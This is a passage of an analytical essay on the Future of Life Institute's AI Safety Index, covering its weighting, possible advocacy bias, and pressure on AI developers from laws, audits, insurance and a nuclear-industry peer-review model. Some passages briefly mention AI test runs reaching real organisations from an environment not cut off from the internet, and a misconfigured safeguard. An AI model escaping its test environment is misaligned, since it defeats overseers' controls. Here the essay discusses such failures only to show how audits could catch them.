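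Some reviewers have strong public opinions about the companies. In Cumming's announcement, Russell asked for proof that developers could reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in 100 million, the standard he cites for nuclear reactors. Anyone who applied that standard would have to fail every company in Existential Safety.

A strong opinion isn't a conflict of interest, however. Experts on a danger often have firm views about it because they have studied it, and a panel without such views might know little about the subject. But FLI picked the panel, and Mistral would probably have picked one less worried about extinction.

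### Three indicators close to FLI's own work

Three of the ten indicators under Information Sharing give companies credit for dealing with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) or for supporting policies like the ones it campaigns for. The three indicators cover whether a company answered FLI's survey, whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, and what positions it has taken on AI safety laws. The table summarises the evidence FLI gave its reviewers.

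| Company | Answered survey | Superintelligence Statement | Positions on AI safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Six staff, no leaders | Endorsed California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315; gave $20 million to a pro-regulation group |
| OpenAI | Yes | Four staff, no leaders | Endorsed SB 315; opposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Five staff, no leaders | Opposed SB 1047; a trade group it belongs to opposed SB 315 |
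| Meta | Yes | None | Lobbied against SB 1047; a trade group it belongs to opposed SB 315 |
| Z.ai | Yes | Chief executive | None listed |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | None | Helped draft China's binding standard on labelling AI content |
| xAI | No | None | Musk supported SB 1047; no company position on other bills |
| DeepSeek | No | None | Helped draft a voluntary Chinese security standard |
| Mistral | No | None | Chief executive called the EU's AI Act "workable" |

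If reviewers weight all ten indicators equally, these three make up

$$\frac{3}{10} \times \frac{1}{6} = 5\%$$

of the total score. The top grade is worth 4.3 points, so they can add at most 0.05 × 4.3 = 0.215 points to the gap between two companies. That would require an A+ on all three for one company and an F on all three for the other.

Dividing the gap between two neighbours in the ranking by 0.05 gives the difference in their average marks on the three indicators needed to explain that gap. A difference above 4.3 is impossible.

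| Neighbours in July 2026 | Gap in total score | Difference in marks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.38 | 7.6 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0.27 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | 0.69 | 13.8 |
| Meta and Z.ai | 0.44 | 8.8 |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Alibaba Cloud and xAI | 0.22 | 4.4 |
| xAI and DeepSeek | 0.18 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | 0.14 | 2.8 |

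With equal weights, the three indicators can't have determined the order of the top four. They could in principle have put xAI above DeepSeek, or DeepSeek above Mistral, but that would take a difference of about three points, which is unlikely because those companies have such similar records on the three. The indicators could more easily have put Z.ai fifth, above Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the Statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. An average difference of 0.2 points, less than the step from a D to a D+, would be enough.

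But reviewers choose their own weights. In FLI's guidance for this domain, the description of each grade covers disclosure, cooperation with outsiders, and the company's position on regulation or oversight. An A includes advocating "stronger safety and accountability standards", and a C includes "mixed or neutral positions on safety regulation". If a reviewer weighted the three parts equally, a company's political position would be worth a third of the domain. That is 5.6 percent of the total, or up to 0.24 points, without counting the survey or the Statement.

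A signature can also count twice. Reviewers saw the signature of Z.ai's chief executive under the Statement indicator and again under openness about extreme risks. But it doesn't seem to have helped Z.ai much, since the company got a D in Information Sharing, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI.

The Statement may have mattered more at the top of the ranking. No other company's leaders signed it, which is unsurprising because it asks them to stop work that several of them regard as their main goal. Suppose the reviewers gave Anthropic an F on this indicator and weighted all ten equally. Anthropic's domain grade was a B+, or at least 3.3, so its average on the other nine indicators must have been at least 3.67. Without the Statement, its total would rise by

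$$\frac{3.67 - 3.3}{6} \approx 0.06$$

to 2.72, a B-. FLI could then no longer report that every company scored C+ or lower. Without the individual grades, nobody outside FLI can tell whether this happened.

### Should a safety grade depend on politics?

There is a reasonable case for grading companies on their lobbying, because a developer that promises outside audits and then fights a law requiring them gives people a reason to doubt the promise. FLI's reviewers criticised OpenAI for its shifting positions and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political group that has raised over $125 million and opposes what it calls burdensome regulation. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helped found the group. OpenAI's head of global affairs says the company doesn't directly fund any such group, so reviewers had to decide how far to hold OpenAI responsible for Brockman's politics.

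A careful company can oppose a bad safety law. Anthropic initially raised concerns about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and its chief executive later gave the bill cautious support. A rater who rewards support for any regulation would have marked Anthropic down at first, even if its concerns improved the bill.

Political donations are even harder to grade. Anthropic's $20 million went to Public First Action, which had raised $80 million by June and is tied to political committees for both parties, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). FLI listed the donation as evidence under its policy indicator. The donation may show that Anthropic sincerely wants regulation, but it also supports a cause close to FLI's own, and it is not evidence of whether Anthropic's models are safe.

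FLI's record of OpenAI's position on SB 53 shows how much room there is for judgement. Its evidence sheet lists "no public stance", while its summary of the reviewers' comments describes OpenAI as having opposed the bill. The sheet also cites a letter in which OpenAI urged California's governor to align with federal and global rules instead of adding his own. A reader could fairly call that either opposition or a preference for national rules.

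### Choosing the danger to grade

FLI's interest in extinction influences the total score far more through the Existential Safety domain than through the three indicators. The domain counts for a sixth of the total, and FLI acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address this subject. Leaving it out gives a company with total $S$ and an Existential Safety score of $E$ a new total of

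$$S' = \frac{6S - E}{5}$$

Without the domain, Anthropic's total would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9, a B-, and OpenAI's from 2.28 to about 2.5, a C+. Every company's grade would stay the same or improve, and the order would not change, except perhaps between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Including the domain makes the industry look worse without favouring any of the leaders.

Grading AI developers on control of very powerful AI is a choice of subject more than a bias. The Access to Medicine Index grades drug companies on access because its founders care about it. FLI can likewise argue that control matters too much to leave out, and it cites prominent AI researchers who agree. Readers who disagree can recalculate the totals from the domain grades, but only roughly, because FLI publishes those grades as letters.

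### How FLI can defend the Index, and what companies object to

FLI can point out that outside experts do the grading, no rated company pays for it, and the standards are absolute. It also publishes the evidence sheets and the companies' survey answers in full, so outsiders can notice the discrepancy over SB 53. The reviewers even criticised Anthropic, the company with the most agreeable politics, for its military work and for dropping its pledge to pause.

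These defences work well against the charge that FLI favours some companies, but less well against the charge that it is too harsh on all of them. Outside experts can share FLI's outlook, and an absolute standard can be too strict. Published evidence helps only with indicators where readers can agree on what counts as good evidence.

Mistral's objection to the framework is partly about open models. NDTV notes that the three Chinese developers in the Index also release open models and finished in the bottom half. But Mistral and these three developers are the only four companies with no published safety framework, so the results can't show whether reviewers penalised them for openness or for having no policy.

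Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, disagrees with FLI more fundamentally. He calls warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and argues that some large companies exaggerate them to win regulations that would lock out smaller competitors. If he is right, much of the Index grades companies on how seriously they take an exaggerated danger. FLI's reviewers read the same statements as evidence that Mistral dismisses real risks, and recommended that the company engage with those risks. No published evidence or outside panel can settle this, because there is no record of catastrophes to check either view against. Mensch also has a commercial interest in his position, since he runs one of the smaller companies that strict rules might hurt.

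### Evaluators who depend on developers

A rater with no advocacy ties may have closer ties to the companies it rates. Outside testers need a developer's permission to examine a model before its release, and some also accept payment from the developer. FLI's reviewers found that payments from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limit the independence of external testing. Other companies disclosed little about whether their testers could publish what they found.

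The small number of developers makes this dependence worse. If a credit agency has 6,800 customers that each pay the same fee, losing one over a bad grade costs it about 0.015 percent of its revenue. A safety tester that worked for all nine developers in the Index would lose 11 percent. One with only three customers would lose a third, and its managers would probably hesitate to publish a damaging report. Developers might not need to threaten a tester, because it would know they could hire someone else next time.

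Even researchers who aren't paid for a particular test can depend on developers for access to a model for their next paper, a grant for their laboratory or jobs for their students. One of FLI's four indicators under Existential Safety gives companies credit for funding and mentoring outside safety researchers and sharing models with them. With equal weights, this indicator makes up 4.2 percent of the total score, or up to 0.18 points. Such support is valuable because much safety research would be impossible without access to the best models. But it also gives a company influence over people who might otherwise criticise it, so a rater should ask what conditions come with the money.

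FLI depends on companies only for survey answers, and it can grade a company that refuses to provide any. In an industry with so few possible customers, a rater funded by an endowment may be more independent of the companies than a commercial one could be. The drawback is that FLI also has a political programme.

### The Corporate Equality Index

Companies have cooperated with an advocacy group's index before. The Human Rights Campaign (HRC), the largest LGBTQ+ civil rights organisation in the US, published its first Corporate Equality Index in 2002. HRC's foundation scores employers from 0 to 100 on policies such as health benefits for transgender staff, and 1,450 businesses took part in the latest edition (Parisi, 2026, *Human Rights Campaign’s equality index sees a 65% decline in Fortune 500*). Companies advertised their high scores, and human resources departments used the criteria as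 a guide to good policies.

The number of Fortune 500 companies submitting information then fell 65 percent, from 377 in 2025 to 131 in 2026, Todd reports in *New HRC Foundation Research Underscores Strength and Strain of Moment*. The total number of participants hardly changed, so smaller employers must have replaced most of the companies that left.

Amazon, Walmart, Target and Verizon had already agreed to stop taking part in outside rankings because of pressure that began in the summer of 2024 from conservative activists and politicians. Todd adds that many of the Fortune 500 companies that dropped out hold federal contracts. A researcher at 1792 Exchange, a conservative watchdog, called the fall in participation "shocking" in Fox News' *Big business pulls back from LGBTQ corporate rankings* (2026).

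The two sides disagree about why companies took part. HRC presents the index as a tool that helps employers do better. *The Corporate Equality Scorecard Nobody Asked for Is Finally in Retreat* (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, compares it to "a protection racket with a glossy annual report" and argues that companies took part because they feared public shaming and activist investors. Each account could be true of some companies. But a company that joined because it feared criticism could also leave if the index's opponents threatened to criticize it.

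Companies that left did not necessarily change their policies. HRC found that 93 percent of Fortune 500 companies, including those that didn't take part, still ban discrimination based on gender identity, and 72 percent offer transgender-inclusive health benefits. It also reports no decline on any criterion among submissions in 2025 and 2026. The last finding is weak evidence, because the companies that stay in an index may be the ones that do well on it.

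Suppose the 131 companies that stayed averaged 98 and the 246 that left would have averaged 88. The average among participants would rise from about 91.5 to 98 without any company improving. HRC's actual scores may reflect a similar effect, since 108 of the 131 remaining companies scored 100.

HRC also reports that companies with leading policies have an average net income more than eight times that of their peers. Big companies earn more and are more likely to have large human resources departments, so the difference probably reflects company size more than the policies. An advocacy group that publishes the figure without this caveat makes itself easy to criticize.

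A boycott would hurt FLI less than HRC, because HRC relies on companies to submit information, while FLI can still grade xAI from public documents after xAI stopped answering its questions. But FLI's grades would involve more guesswork if more companies stopped answering. Four of the five US companies answered its survey in December, and four did in July, when Meta joined and xAI dropped out. If a US government hostile to AI regulation made cooperating with FLI politically awkward, the other four might stop answering too. They would be more likely to do so if they could dismiss the survey as part of a campaign against them.

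### Safeguards that outsiders could check

The easiest improvement would be for FLI to publish two totals, one with and one without the three indicators close to its own work. If the totals were nearly the same, as they probably would be for most companies, the objection would be much weaker. Reviewers would need to grade those indicators separately, which would take them a few minutes. The indicator's definition describes the Superintelligence Statement as an open letter backed by a broad coalition, and FLI should add that it organised the letter.

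A rater that campaigns on AI could also judge companies on something more neutral than agreement with its policies. Reviewers could ask whether a company discloses all its lobbying, including through trade groups, and whether its positions match its own safety promises. A company that had promised independent audits would lose marks for lobbying against a law that required them, while one that had openly opposed such a law from the start would not. Reviewers could also ask company leaders what evidence would make them stop development, instead of whether they signed a particular letter.

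FLI could show how much each reviewer affects the results without revealing who gave which grade. It would recalculate each total leaving out each reviewer in turn, then publish the highest and lowest results. If five reviewers gave a company 3.0, 3.0, 2.7, 2.7 and 1.0 in one domain, the average would be 2.48. Leaving out the harshest reviewer would raise it to 2.85, while leaving out one of the most generous would lower it to 2.35. A wide range would show that one reviewer had a large effect. It would not show whether the panel as a whole was harsh, so FLI should also invite a few qualified sceptics of extinction risk to grade the same evidence.

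Reviewers and directors should also disclose shares, grants, jobs and campaign roles connected with AI, and reviewers should not grade indicators based on their own projects. Disclosure alone would do little to change the grades, but it would let readers decide which ones to distrust. A general conflict-of-interest policy is less useful to outsiders, who can't see when anyone applies it.

Moving the Index to a separate organisation would do the most to keep rating apart from campaigning. The new body could have its own board and press office, and several years of guaranteed funding from FLI, which would have no control over the indicators, the reviewers or the announcement of results. FLI already gives more than half of its annual spending to other charities, so it could afford this. The reviewers might hold the same opinions, but a company that received a D could no longer complain that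 the people announcing the grade were also running advertisements against its industry.

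## Publicity, law, audits and insurance as sources of pressure

Even a perfectly independent rater needs somebody to act on its grades. Shareholders in the listed developers mostly can't, because founders control the votes. That leaves the public, the companies' own staff, governments and insurers, who differ greatly in what they know and what they can do to a company.

### How companies have responded to AI grades

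A company embarrassed by a low grade may lose customers, recruits or goodwill among officials. Such losses are hard to measure, so the best evidence is what companies do after a grade appears.

The easiest response to observe is whether companies answer the Future of Life Institute (FLI) survey. According to FLI's *Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai answered for the summer 2025 edition, which graded seven companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them that winter, making five of eight. Five of nine answered in summer 2026, when Meta joined and xAI dropped out. More companies take part than in mid-2025, but answering takes a few hours of staff time and counts towards the grade, so it is weak evidence that a company has changed a safeguard. It is also hard to tell why xAI didn't answer. FLI sent the survey on 20 April, less than eight weeks before xAI's parent company went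 public, and lawyers tend to discourage voluntary statements at such times.

A new policy would be better evidence. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic published part of its own that December, about two weeks after the winter grades came out. The published part covers suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, allows anonymous reports and commits the company to regular checks on whether the system works, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders who want to raise concerns.

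The dates suggest that the Index worked, but there are at least three other explanations. AIWI had been campaigning since July 2025 for companies to publish these policies, with more than 35 signatories. Before Anthropic saw its winter grade, it told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that it expected to publish more soon, according to the survey answers in FLI's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). California's SB 53, which protects AI whistleblowers, was about to take effect on 1 January 2026, and Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, cite research showing that companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. Koch founded AIWI, and AIWI supported FLI's research on whistleblowing policies, so the campaign and the Index were not fully separate sources of pressure.

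Safety frameworks raise the same difficulty. At the end of 2024, the Future of Life Institute gave Meta and xAI an F for their frameworks. In February 2025, Meta published one and xAI published a draft. But at the Seoul summit, months before the grades, both had promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris that February. Legal deadlines may also explain Meta's more recent improvement, since the Future of Life Institute itself reports that companies were updating their frameworks as deadlines approached in the US and EU.

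Meta's overall score rose from 0.65 in the first edition to 1.32 in July 2026, while xAI's fell from 0.75 to 0.65. The indicators changed in between, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Neither the view that bad grades make companies improve nor the view that they have no effect easily explains both results.

FLI could run an experiment to test whether publishing a recommendation makes companies more likely to adopt it. Its reviewers could write six recommendations for each company, publish three chosen at random, and hold back the other three until the next edition. With nine companies, that would give 27 published recommendations and 27 unpublished ones. If companies adopted 12 of the published ones and only 3 of the others, chance alone would produce a gap that large in favour of publication less than 1 percent of the time. The small number of companies would matter less because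 the experiment compares recommendations within each company. Reviewers might reasonably refuse to hold back urgent recommendations, but they could leave those out of the experiment.

### Staff as users of a rating

A developer's researchers are expensive and hard to replace, so it has reason to care what they think. A low grade might put off a recruit choosing between two offers. Current employees usually know more about a company's safeguards than any rater does, and they need a safe way to report problems.

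OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a scandal over agreements that required departing employees not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares. The Information reports that one unnamed company answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only companies of the nine with a published policy.

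Employees have good reason to check how a channel works before using it. AIWI cites figures from the US securities regulator, the SEC: 75 percent of people behind successful cases had first reported the problem inside their company, and so had 95 percent of those in documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same group of people, those who reported internally first would have been

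$$\frac{0.95/0.75}{0.05/0.25} \approx 6.3$$

times as likely to suffer retaliation. They describe different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different, but the risk looks serious. The Future of Life Institute found that even the better AI policies score close to zero on standards for investigating a report and on checks that the system works. Its reviewers also thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had whistleblowing records that did not match their policies. A rater can help here by telling employees what their company's policy leaves out.

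### What the new laws require

Governments can do more to a company than embarrass it. The three measures in the table differ mainly in who checks companies and what happens to those that fail.

| Measure | Who checks the company | What they check | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Compliance with the Act, including tests of the model itself | Fines, restrictions, withdrawal of a model |
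| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor the company hires | Whether the company follows its own framework | Civil penalties |
| White House accord | An independent auditor or evaluator that works with the company | Whether controls and monitoring work as intended | None |

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and require access to the model through its programming interface or source code. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers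 must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. The fines don't depend on a private rater's grade, but a rater's findings could still matter because a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model the panel thinks poses a systemic risk.

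Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, it requires annual audits of frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require outside audits of these companies. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* says the auditor must assess whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The company then publishes a summary, and regulators receive a redacted version. The law also bans retaliation against staff who report violations and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts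 AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois law's penalties are small for companies of this size. The website Tech Jack Solutions puts the maximum at $3 million per violation, but cautions that the figure should be checked against the bill. Anthropic took in that much about every 35 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. Publicly failing an audit would probably hurt more than the fine, so the law still relies partly on embarrassment, though that embarrassment would be based on much better evidence.

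The value of an audit against a company's own framework also depends on how much the company commits to in it. A company with thresholds as loose as xAI's could follow its framework, pass its audit and still deserve a D. Somebody outside the company has to judge whether the commitments are good enough, and raters can do that from public documents.

AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with the state and give the public a way to report auditor misconduct. The registry would help outsiders spot an auditor who keeps passing companies that later have serious incidents, but registration alone would not show that an auditor knows how to audit a frontier model.

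### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, assign an internal team to check that the controls work, work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

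The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It names no common auditor and no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The companies will meet to agree on standards, and according to the text, it may later make sense to write the steps into law. The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four promises mentions publishing their findings. A company could therefore keep all of its promises without giving a rater any new evidence.

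Twelve weeks earlier, FLI had advised Google DeepMind and Meta to set up audits and had criticised xAI for having no audit or oversight body. All three have now promised outside audits. The Hugging Face intrusion and a White House meeting came between the Index and these promises, and either seems a more likely cause, though the Index may have helped spread the idea.

Voluntary federal testing has the same secrecy problem. In August, the administration and the leading companies reviewed a framework for evaluating models, which the administration then declined to publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" in Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Without the framework, outsiders can't judge whether a model that passed met a demanding standard.

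The strongest government action so far was the June export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials were reacting to what the models could do, not to Anthropic's grade, which was the highest in the Index.

### What an auditor can see

An outside rater has to trust much of what a company reports, while an auditor with access to systems, records and staff can check some of it directly. The table uses questions drawn from earlier incidents and FLI's criticisms.

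| Question | Outside rater's evidence | What an auditor with access can do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the biology safeguard cover all traffic? | The company's description | Compare system settings with samples of live traffic |
| Is the hacking test cut off from the internet? | A report after something goes wrong | Try to connect from inside the test |
| Did leaders overrule the safety team? | Leaks, or an admission | Read the release records and interview both sides |
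| Did testing finish before staff began using the model? | Published dates, if any | Compare time-stamped test and access logs |

The last question matters because OpenAI told FLI that it had used a model broadly inside the company for a period before outside testing was complete. No other company disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, so a rater can't tell whether the others do better.

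An auditor can't check everything and has to sample. If a fault affects a fraction $x$ of a company's traffic, the sample size that gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected case is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-x)}$$

If a safeguard is off for 1 percent of traffic, the auditor needs a sample of about 300 messages, which could be checked in a few days. But the sample has to be drawn from all the traffic. The safeguard that Anthropic wrongly believed was on had failed for some of the company's contractors, and an auditor who sampled only ordinary customers would have missed the failure.

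Rare incidents are much harder to find. Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed reached real organisations. An auditor who picked runs at random would need to read about 55,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of these. Software can narrow the search, but it makes more sense to test the control, because one attempt to reach the internet from inside the test environment could have revealed the misunderstanding behind all six runs.

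Access doesn't make an auditor independent, and Illinois developers will hire their own auditors from a small field. Tech Jack Solutions doubts that enough qualified auditors exist yet. A yearly audit can also fall behind changes in a company's policy. At the pace Anthropic has revised its policy, a year would cover between two and three versions, so the auditor would have to say which version the company had followed and when.

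### What happened when regulators relied on credit ratings

A government that finds outside evidence useful might want to write a safety grade into law, so that a developer with a B could skip an inspection or win a federal contract. Bank regulators did something similar with credit ratings.

After the 1936 rule that kept banks out of low-rated bonds, the SEC went further in 1975. It let brokers hold less capital against bonds with high ratings from agencies it recognised, and other regulators adopted the same list of agencies. By 2001, US banks' capital requirements for many mortgage bonds depended on the rating. The basic calculation was

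$$\text{required capital} = 8\% \times \text{risk weight} \times \text{amount held}$$

Ordinary home loans had a risk weight of 50 percent, so a bank with $100 million of them needed $4 million of capital. Top-rated mortgage bonds had a risk weight of 20 percent. If the bank exchanged its loans for $100 million of these bonds, it needed only $1.6 million of capital, even if the loans behind the bonds were just as risky as the ones it gave up.

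The bank therefore wanted a high rating whether or not it believed the rating. The seller, who paid the agency, wanted one too because top-rated bonds were easier to sell. Neither gained much from a stricter analyst. Official reliance on ratings gave the agencies customers who had to use their product, but it did not make the ratings more accurate. The agencies rated Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, investment grade until four days before it went bankrupt in 2001. The mortgage bond ratings later failed on a far larger scale.

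A legal reward for a good AI grade would create the same demand for lenient ratings. No developer has a B from FLI, so companies would look for a rater willing to give them one, and new raters would have an incentive to do so. A lenient AI rater would not later have its grades checked against a record of defaults, as credit agencies did.

Regulators could use grades more safely as a reason to inspect a company. If a poor grade from any recognised rater could trigger an inspection, a company would gain nothing by finding a more lenient rater, because the harshest grade would still count. A campaigning rater could then trigger an inspection of a company it disliked. But the inspectors would check the company's records themselves, so an unjustified low grade would take up some of the company's time without taking away its licence to sell.

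### Insurance

An insurer can put pressure on a company by charging more, excluding some kinds of loss or refusing cover. It also has a reason to assess the risk accurately, because it loses money if it underestimates it. In principle, a developer with good safeguards would pay a lower premium.

Anthropic warned investors in its listing documents that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports. The documents also describe insurance for AI risks as new and still developing, so the company may be unable to buy some kinds of cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

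Insurers have been reducing cover for smaller AI losses too. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for ordinary business liability policies across 49 states. Some special AI policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer can't explain. A frontier developer would struggle to buy useful cover on those terms, because it changes its models often and nobody can fully explain them.

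In October 2025, OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance cover for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that sources disputed that figure. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to pay for large lawsuits. A company that covers its own losses has a reason to avoid them, but no insurer asks to see its safeguards.

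Low limits also blunt the incentive. Take the company from the earlier example, with a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, and suppose it has $300 million of cover. The insurer expects to pay

$$0.01 \times \$300\ \text{million} = \$3\ \text{million a year}$$

for that catastrophe. A precaution that halves the risk would cut a fair premium by $1.5 million, while saving the public an average of $50 billion a year. Premiums respond much better to common losses. If the company also had a 20 percent chance each year of a lawsuit that used up the whole policy, halving that risk would be worth $30 million. An insurer would therefore press the company to deal with lawsuits long before it worried about losing control of a model.

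The AI insurance market may improve. Semafor compares it with cyber insurance in the 2010s, when insurers lost heavily because they had little claims data, then raised prices, narrowed cover and built better models. But those insurers had a steady supply of claims to learn from. Insurers could learn a good deal about copyright losses or faulty AI agents from claims, but not much about a disaster that has never happened.

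### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The US nuclear power industry already has a rating system that works with few companies and very rare disasters, and it combines expert visits with insurance. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Public support for nuclear power in the US fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, although only one plant had failed. That December, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, David Victor, a policy professor at the University of California, San Diego, describes these companies as "hostages of each other" because the worst operator could ruin the industry for everyone.

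Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers from other power companies, who know from their own work what poor operation and maintenance look like. The team watches the operators, reads maintenance records, interviews staff and compares what it sees with INPO's standards. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the grades, but the companies' chief executives learn how the plants compare at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face people whose businesses the plant puts at risk. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also considers the grades when setting premiums.

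INPO has a government regulator behind it. In 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but the plant had not changed enough. After the shutdown, INPO told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the top executives soon left. Pressure from other companies was much more effective once the plant could not reopen without the regulator's permission.

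In the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), Victor credits INPO with making reactors safer and more profitable. He sits on INPO's advisory board, and the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. He thinks AI companies could build something similar, and sees a similarity to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed.

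AI lacks several conditions that helped INPO.

| Condition | US nuclear power | Frontier AI in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing regulator | Can refuse a licence or shut a plant | No agency licenses models |
| Shared liability | All operators help pay for one operator's large accident | Each developer faces its own claims |
| Engineering standards | Decades of experience with similar machines | Little agreement on safe thresholds or how to test for them |
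| Commercial rivalry | Low in 1979, when most companies served their own areas | Intense competition for customers and researchers |

The export-control order against Anthropic shows that the US government can stop a release, but there was no licensing process with published standards that a peer reviewer could build on. Anthropic has since offered lawmakers a draft bill that comes closer to such a process. The bill would let the government block a model that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund*. Victor doubts that the government can still credibly threaten to intervene, which he considers perhaps AI's biggest problem, since industries tend to police themselves when they fear something worse.

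Shared liability gives nuclear operators a direct financial interest in one another's safety. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator has to contribute up to roughly $160 million for each reactor it owns. A company with four reactors could owe about $640 million for another company's accident. Google has no similar obligation to pay if an xAI model causes a disaster. It might suffer from the public reaction, but it might also gain xAI's customers.

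Rivalry also makes inspections harder. An engineer inspecting another power company's plant could learn little that would help take its customers, but an OpenAI researcher inspecting Anthropic could learn a great deal. Victor expects few AI companies to lend out key employees or risk their secrets, so he suggests hiring concerned engineers as full-time reviewers instead. They would need good salaries and would probably have to be barred from quickly returning to a developer. Without settled standards, two competent teams could still disagree about whether the same company's safeguards were adequate.

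Membership might be a problem too. INPO is voluntary, and until recently every US operator joined. Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups* cites E&E News reporting that only one of nine new nuclear companies has signed up. Start-ups with little money and no reputation to protect may see peer review as a burden. An AI equivalent of INPO could easily attract only the developers that already answer surveys.

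INPO can keep its grades private because an insurer and a regulator can act on a nuclear plant's failings without public pressure. Staff also speak more freely to inspectors who won't publish what they hear. AI companies might like INPO's confidentiality best, but they have no licensing regulator and hardly any insurance, so adopting secret grades now would remove public embarrassment before anything stronger had replaced it. A peer-review body for AI should therefore publish at least each company's overall grade and whether it fixed the most serious problems, and keep only the technical details and the names of staff confidential.
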